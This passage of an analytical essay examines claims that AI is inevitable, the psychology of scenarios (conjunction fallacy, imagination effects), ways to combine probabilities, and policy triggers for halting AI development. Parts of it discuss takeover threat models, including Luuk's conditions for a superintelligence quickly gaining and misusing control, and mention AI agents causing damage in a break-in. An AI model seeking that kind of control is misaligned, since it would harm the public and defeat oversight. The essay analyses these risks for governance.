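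There is little evidence on whether China would hold back if America did. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk, but he is a campaigner and gave no details. China's dismissal of the call to slow down suggests that it would not hold back. In late September the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks don't limit anything yet, but they give each side a chance to find out what the other would accept.

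Grace adds that a country can't consistently claim to be helpless to slow AI development. If only China is keeping America from passing strict laws, then China could propose a joint slowdown and expect America to agree. The same is true the other way round.

### Who says that AI is inevitable, and to what effect

Critics also argue that talk of inevitability serves the people who use it and helps to bring about what they predict. The second claim is easier to test, because testing it doesn't require knowing anyone's motives.

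*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, describes a study in which Bareis and Katzenbach found that AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this commits countries to AI, because they need returns on their investments and have to keep their promises. The documents don't show what the governments would have done if they had thought AI was optional.

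Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears extinction; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They conclude that all three camps treat the path of AI as fixed and so narrow the range of policies that people consider. Their account of the texts supports this only in part. MIRI wants an international halt or strict controls, and DAIR holds that people can reshape or refuse AI. Andreessen's manifesto fits the conclusion best. The study uses only one text for each camp and doesn't measure what lawmakers did after reading it, so it can suggest how such stories might influence policy but can't show that they do.

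Better evidence comes from decisions that people explained by citing their rivals. Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors, and most of the leading companies had moved their own safety thresholds as competition increased. These cases show that a company can become less willing to stop when it expects others to carry on. Carlsmith also warns that this expectation can be self-fulfilling. But a company can form it by watching its rivals' products, without hearing anyone call AI inevitable, so the effect of the word itself remains unproven.

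The charge about motives is mostly suspicion. An executive who calls AI unstoppable may want to discourage regulation, and one who calls for a slowdown may want to protect a lead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether Amodei's call was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". There is a financial case for the second reading, because slower development could improve Anthropic's profits. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27% of this went on serving paying customers.

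Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. Tech Trenches, though hostile to the company, admits that this proves little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. The suspicion of a profit motive is also too flexible, because if speeding up is treated as greed and slowing down as protecting profits, no behaviour could count against it.

The motive behind a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could find out whether the company really waited six weeks, even without knowing why.

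## Writing and using a scenario without overstating it

A writer can label a scenario honestly and still leave readers too confident that its events will happen. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and their experiments suggest how to reduce it.

### What stories do to judgement

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension, because relations could also break down without an invasion. Yet the average estimate (a geometric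 mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the invasion supplying a cause for the break. People find it natural to ask how likely the break would be after an invasion, and the high answer influences their estimate of how likely both events are to happen.

The forecasters have a partial defence. None of them saw both questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger the others had overlooked. A scenario can help readers in the same way, but a reader who becomes more worried after reading one can't tell whether it revealed a neglected danger or only made a familiar one vivid.

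Other experiments showed people both statements at once. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. They might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so the researchers changed that option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake with the original wording.

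Some people may also take "probable" to mean "plausible", but that can't explain all the errors. In another experiment, students bet on a sequence of rolls of a coloured die and could win $25 if it appeared. One sequence was the same as a shorter one but with an extra roll at the front, so it could win only when the shorter one also appeared. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, because its mix of colours looked more typical of the die. Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary life.

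In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the finding to predictions about technology and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. The question is also worth asking about sceptics' predictions.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win record. Asking students to explain the imagined event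 as well made no difference. Carter did win, so imagining his victory made students' expectations more accurate, but it gave them no new information about the election.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same effect in political experts. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change. The effect was larger for experts than for well-informed amateurs. It was also larger for open-minded experts than for those committed to one big idea, although the open-minded experts were generally better forecasters.

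Experts in these exercises often gave alternative outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and more detail made the problem worse. For example, a person might give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance, then read three detailed stories about different ways it could begin and give them 15%, 12% and 10%. If only one of the three can happen, this person has raised the chance of an explosion from 20% to 37% without any new evidence. Tetlock also found limited evidence that scenario exercises made forecasts less accurate.

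A later experiment, which Tetlock co-authored, found more favorable results for scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. The volunteers then forecast real political events for months. Those trained in scenarios were slightly more accurate than those with no training, and those trained in probability were slightly more accurate still. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier scores for forecasts in a question's first week were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale where lower is better and 2 is the worst score.

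The scenario training taught people to consider more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These warnings may explain why the training helped when Tetlock's earlier exercises apparently did not, though Mellers and colleagues did not test the warnings separately. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in avoiding such biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

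Counting cases also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, only 25% made this mistake, and only 11% did when they were first asked how many of the men were over 55. Readers of a scenario can similarly imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many are left after each step.

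### Combining steps and routes

Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

However, the steps may well be correlated. If all six would happen with continued investment and none without it, the scenario has an 80% chance, the same as each step. At the other extreme, each step might fail in different circumstances. Six 20% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so at least one step could fail in every case, and the scenario would never happen. Writers can avoid this uncertainty by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happen, as in the four-premise version of Wang's argument.

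This method is easy to abuse, because a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If someone splits the journey to work into twenty steps and cautiously gives each a 95% chance of success, the calculated chance of arriving is only 36%. Most people arrive nearly every day, so the estimates for the steps must be too low.

An outcome can also be more likely than any single scenario that leads to it. If three independent routes to an outcome each have a 26% chance of happening, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) makes this kind of argument, setting out several ways AI could become dangerous, any one of which might be enough for a catastrophe. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees, the diagrams engineers draw to work out how a machine could fail, for the same purpose.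 Fault trees join events with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one would do.

Routes to the same outcome are rarely independent, because they tend to share steps. The table again uses three routes of six steps, with each step 80% likely.

| Opening steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One | 56% |
| Three | 45% |
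| Five | 33% |
| All six | 26% |

Most scenarios of an intelligence explosion depend on AI systems taking over AI research and on the improvements continuing. Anyone who doubts that the improvements would continue has a reason to doubt all of these scenarios, and another scenario of the same kind does little to answer that doubt.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, combines "and" and "or" in a chain of conditions for a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks of superintelligence appearing. The system must either have the knowledge it needs already or acquire it quickly. It must also turn that knowledge into control over the world quickly, and then misuse it quickly. With invented numbers, if there is a 30% chance that it starts with enough knowledge, and otherwise a 40% chance that it can learn enough in time,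 the knowledge condition has a 58% chance:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

Luuk thinks that learning would be too slow for a fast catastrophe wherever it requires physical experiments. In his simulations, a searcher that always chose the best available experiment needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each test took one. Since Luuk chose the testing times, these results can't show how long real experiments would take. They do show that a dispute about a fast catastrophe may depend less on the system's intelligence than on what it still has to learn and whether it can learn that on a computer. His conditions cover only a fast catastrophe, so multiplying their probabilities would leave out the chance of a slow one.

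### Whether catastrophic stories distract people

Some critics worry that frightening scenarios distract from harm that AI is already doing. The Lowy Institute commentary claims that visions of utopia or extinction can cause people to overlook plagiarism, misinformation and discrimination, but it does not test this.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less worried about the harms AI causes now. In three online survey experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

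This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in what people worry about. It is weaker evidence about institutions, since parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing the same message for years.

Hoes and Gilardi varied how dangerous AI seemed, not how inevitable, so their results don't show whether reading that nobody can stop AI makes people feel less able to influence it. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same story with the same stated probability but different endings. One group would read that the outcome is unavoidable, and the other would read about a decision that could still prevent it. The researchers could then ask how much control people think society has and offer them a chance to write to a politician, since their actions would be better evidence of fatalism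 than their answers.

### A drafting procedure, applied to Alexandr Wang's statement

Someone who writes a scenario can prevent many misunderstandings in seven steps:

1. Define the outcome precisely enough for believers and sceptics to agree on whether it has happened.
2. State the conditions that the story assumes.
3. Mark the points where somebody's decision changes the path.
4. Write at least one rival scenario.
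5. Attach probabilities, or say plainly that there are none.
6. Name signs that people could observe, with dates.
7. Say what would lead you to retire the scenario.

In November 2026, Wang posted, "Superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams took his post as an implicit reaction to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had just said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang gave no date or probability for superintelligence's arrival, so no event could show his claim to be wrong. His next sentence, that what humanity does over the coming year will have great consequences, shows that he doesn't think everything is settled.

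A writer can start defining the outcome with Wang's description of AI "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field. The writer still needs to list the fields and explain how to compare AI's work with people's. Wang's phrase "1,000 times smarter" is best left out unless someone can say how to measure it.

The main condition is that the industry carries on as it is, which Wang called the "default path". According to Hudson Institute, Herman Kahn thought a scenario should begin from a reasonable version of the present and show people behaving as they are likely to behave, but he also warned writers not to limit themselves to the most probable case. The starting point should have a date, because descriptions of AI become outdated quickly.

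Wang was vague about decisions. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of an alternative to the default path and didn't say that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. A writer who marks decisions in a scenario has to state who could do what, and when. Fithian named one such decision, to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

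A rival scenario should differ in how events unfold, not only in whether they end well. Harillo Pla criticises pairs of stories that offer only a paradise and a nightmare, and suggests, for example, a future in which AI advises people while they continue to govern. This adds another ending, but a sceptic who doubts that AI will become that capable needs a story that diverges earlier. *AI 2027* has the same limitation, since its two endings share one account of how AI becomes capable. In a useful rival to Wang's story, AI would automate most programming, but slow experiments would still hold back research in other fields.

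People with a favourite theory may need a rival scenario most. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently. Someone who believes technology follows fixed laws may find it just as hard to imagine a different future.

Planners disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, defends using plausibility instead, drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle. In Shackle's theory, people judge how much each outcome would surprise them. Unlike probabilities, these judgements don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a planner can find several incompatible futures equally unsurprising. This suits a scenario whose writer has no idea of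 the odds, but a government that has to choose between costly policies will still give some futures more weight than others. People can also give useful probabilities for events that happen only once. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, thousands of volunteers in one project made over a million forecasts of more than 500 such events, and researchers could then score the forecasts.

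Wang's sentence could become the following scenario. The details are invented and he has not endorsed them.

> In December 2026 people still direct AI research, but AI makes it much faster. This scenario assumes that no company or government slows development by more than a few months. By the end of 2027, one company's AI systems complete month-long research projects without help. During 2028 they do most of the work on their successor, which improves on its predecessor more than any earlier model did. The company could wait for outsiders to test this model before letting it build the next one, but it decides not to. In 2030 a single AI system produces better work than leading human specialists in 45 of 50 fields that an independent panel chose in advance. This is one way events could go, with no probability attached. If no AI system can complete month-long research projects without help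 by the end of 2028, the scenario should be dropped.

As a forecast, it could read:

> There is a 17% chance that, by 31 December 2030, a single AI system will produce better work than leading human specialists in at least 45 of 50 fields that an independent panel chose in advance. The chance is 5% if the United States and China agree on binding limits by the end of 2028, and 20% if they don't.

The overall figure of 17% assumes a 20% chance of an agreement, with a 5% risk if there is one and a 20% risk if there isn't (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%). Someone who disagrees can say whether they dispute the estimates of risk from the technology or the chance of a political agreement.

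Because the forecast covers every route to the outcome and the scenario describes only one, anyone who accepts the forecast must give the scenario a chance of 17% or less. A reader who finds the scenario more believable than the forecast is making the same mistake as the students who were asked about Linda.

Dropping the scenario wouldn't refute the forecast, because superintelligence might arrive by another route. But the writer should say publicly that the scenario has failed, and not just move its dates.

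Denials need the same treatment as forecasts. In response to alarm about superintelligence, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming", and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Her warning about those people may be right even if superintelligence does arrive. To make her denial testable, she could give the outcome in the forecast a probability, for example less than 1%. What happens would then be evidence for either her estimate or one of 17%.

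### Choosing measures and setting triggers

A government with several scenarios can start by looking for measures whose benefits exceed their costs in every scenario. The table compares three measures with doing nothing, using invented numbers for benefits minus costs.

| Measure | Progress stalls | Progress stays steady | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a person's permission before an AI agent does anything irreversible | +1 | +3 | +5 |
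| Pass a law that allows an emergency halt, and train people to enforce it | −1 | −1 | +20 |
| Halt the training of larger models now | −10 | −10 | +30 |

The permission rule is worth adopting whatever the probabilities are. Luuk supports such measures because restricting what AI agents may do is useful however capable they are. In his simulations of purely digital work, requiring authorisation cut a highly capable searcher's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because even the capable searcher had to wait for approval. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also shows that AI agents can do damage without being superintelligent.

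Preparing for a halt is worthwhile if the chance of an intelligence explosion is above about 5%, but halting now is worthwhile only if it is above 25%. A government that puts the chance at 10% should therefore adopt the permission rule, prepare for a halt and decide in advance what would make it go further.

A trigger should be much more likely to happen if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the government chooses a second doubling of the pace of AI research within a year as its trigger, and thinks this is four times as likely if an explosion is coming. Seeing it should raise the government's estimate of the chance of an explosion from 10% to about 31%, which is above the threshold for a halt. A sign that is only twice as likely would raise it to 18%, which isn't enough. Two such signs together would be enough if they were independent, but two benchmarks that test the same skill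 shouldn't count as two signs.

The trigger also has to come early enough. If officials need six months to enforce a halt, a sign that appears three months before the explosion is too late, so they would have to use an earlier, less reliable sign or prepare to act faster. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) pointed out that many reports and war games had warned of a pandemic like COVID-19. Many countries were still unprepared when it came. Officials are more likely to act on a warning if they have already agreed who will do what.

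AI companies have shown how triggers can fail. Most of the leading companies moved their own thresholds, and Anthropic came so close to one of its thresholds that people could argue about whether it had been crossed. A government can reduce both problems by having someone outside the companies do the measuring and by deciding beforehand what to do if a result is too close to the threshold to be sure. With the numbers in the table, failing to halt before an explosion is three times as bad as halting when none is coming, so the government should be willing to accept up to three false alarms for every real one.
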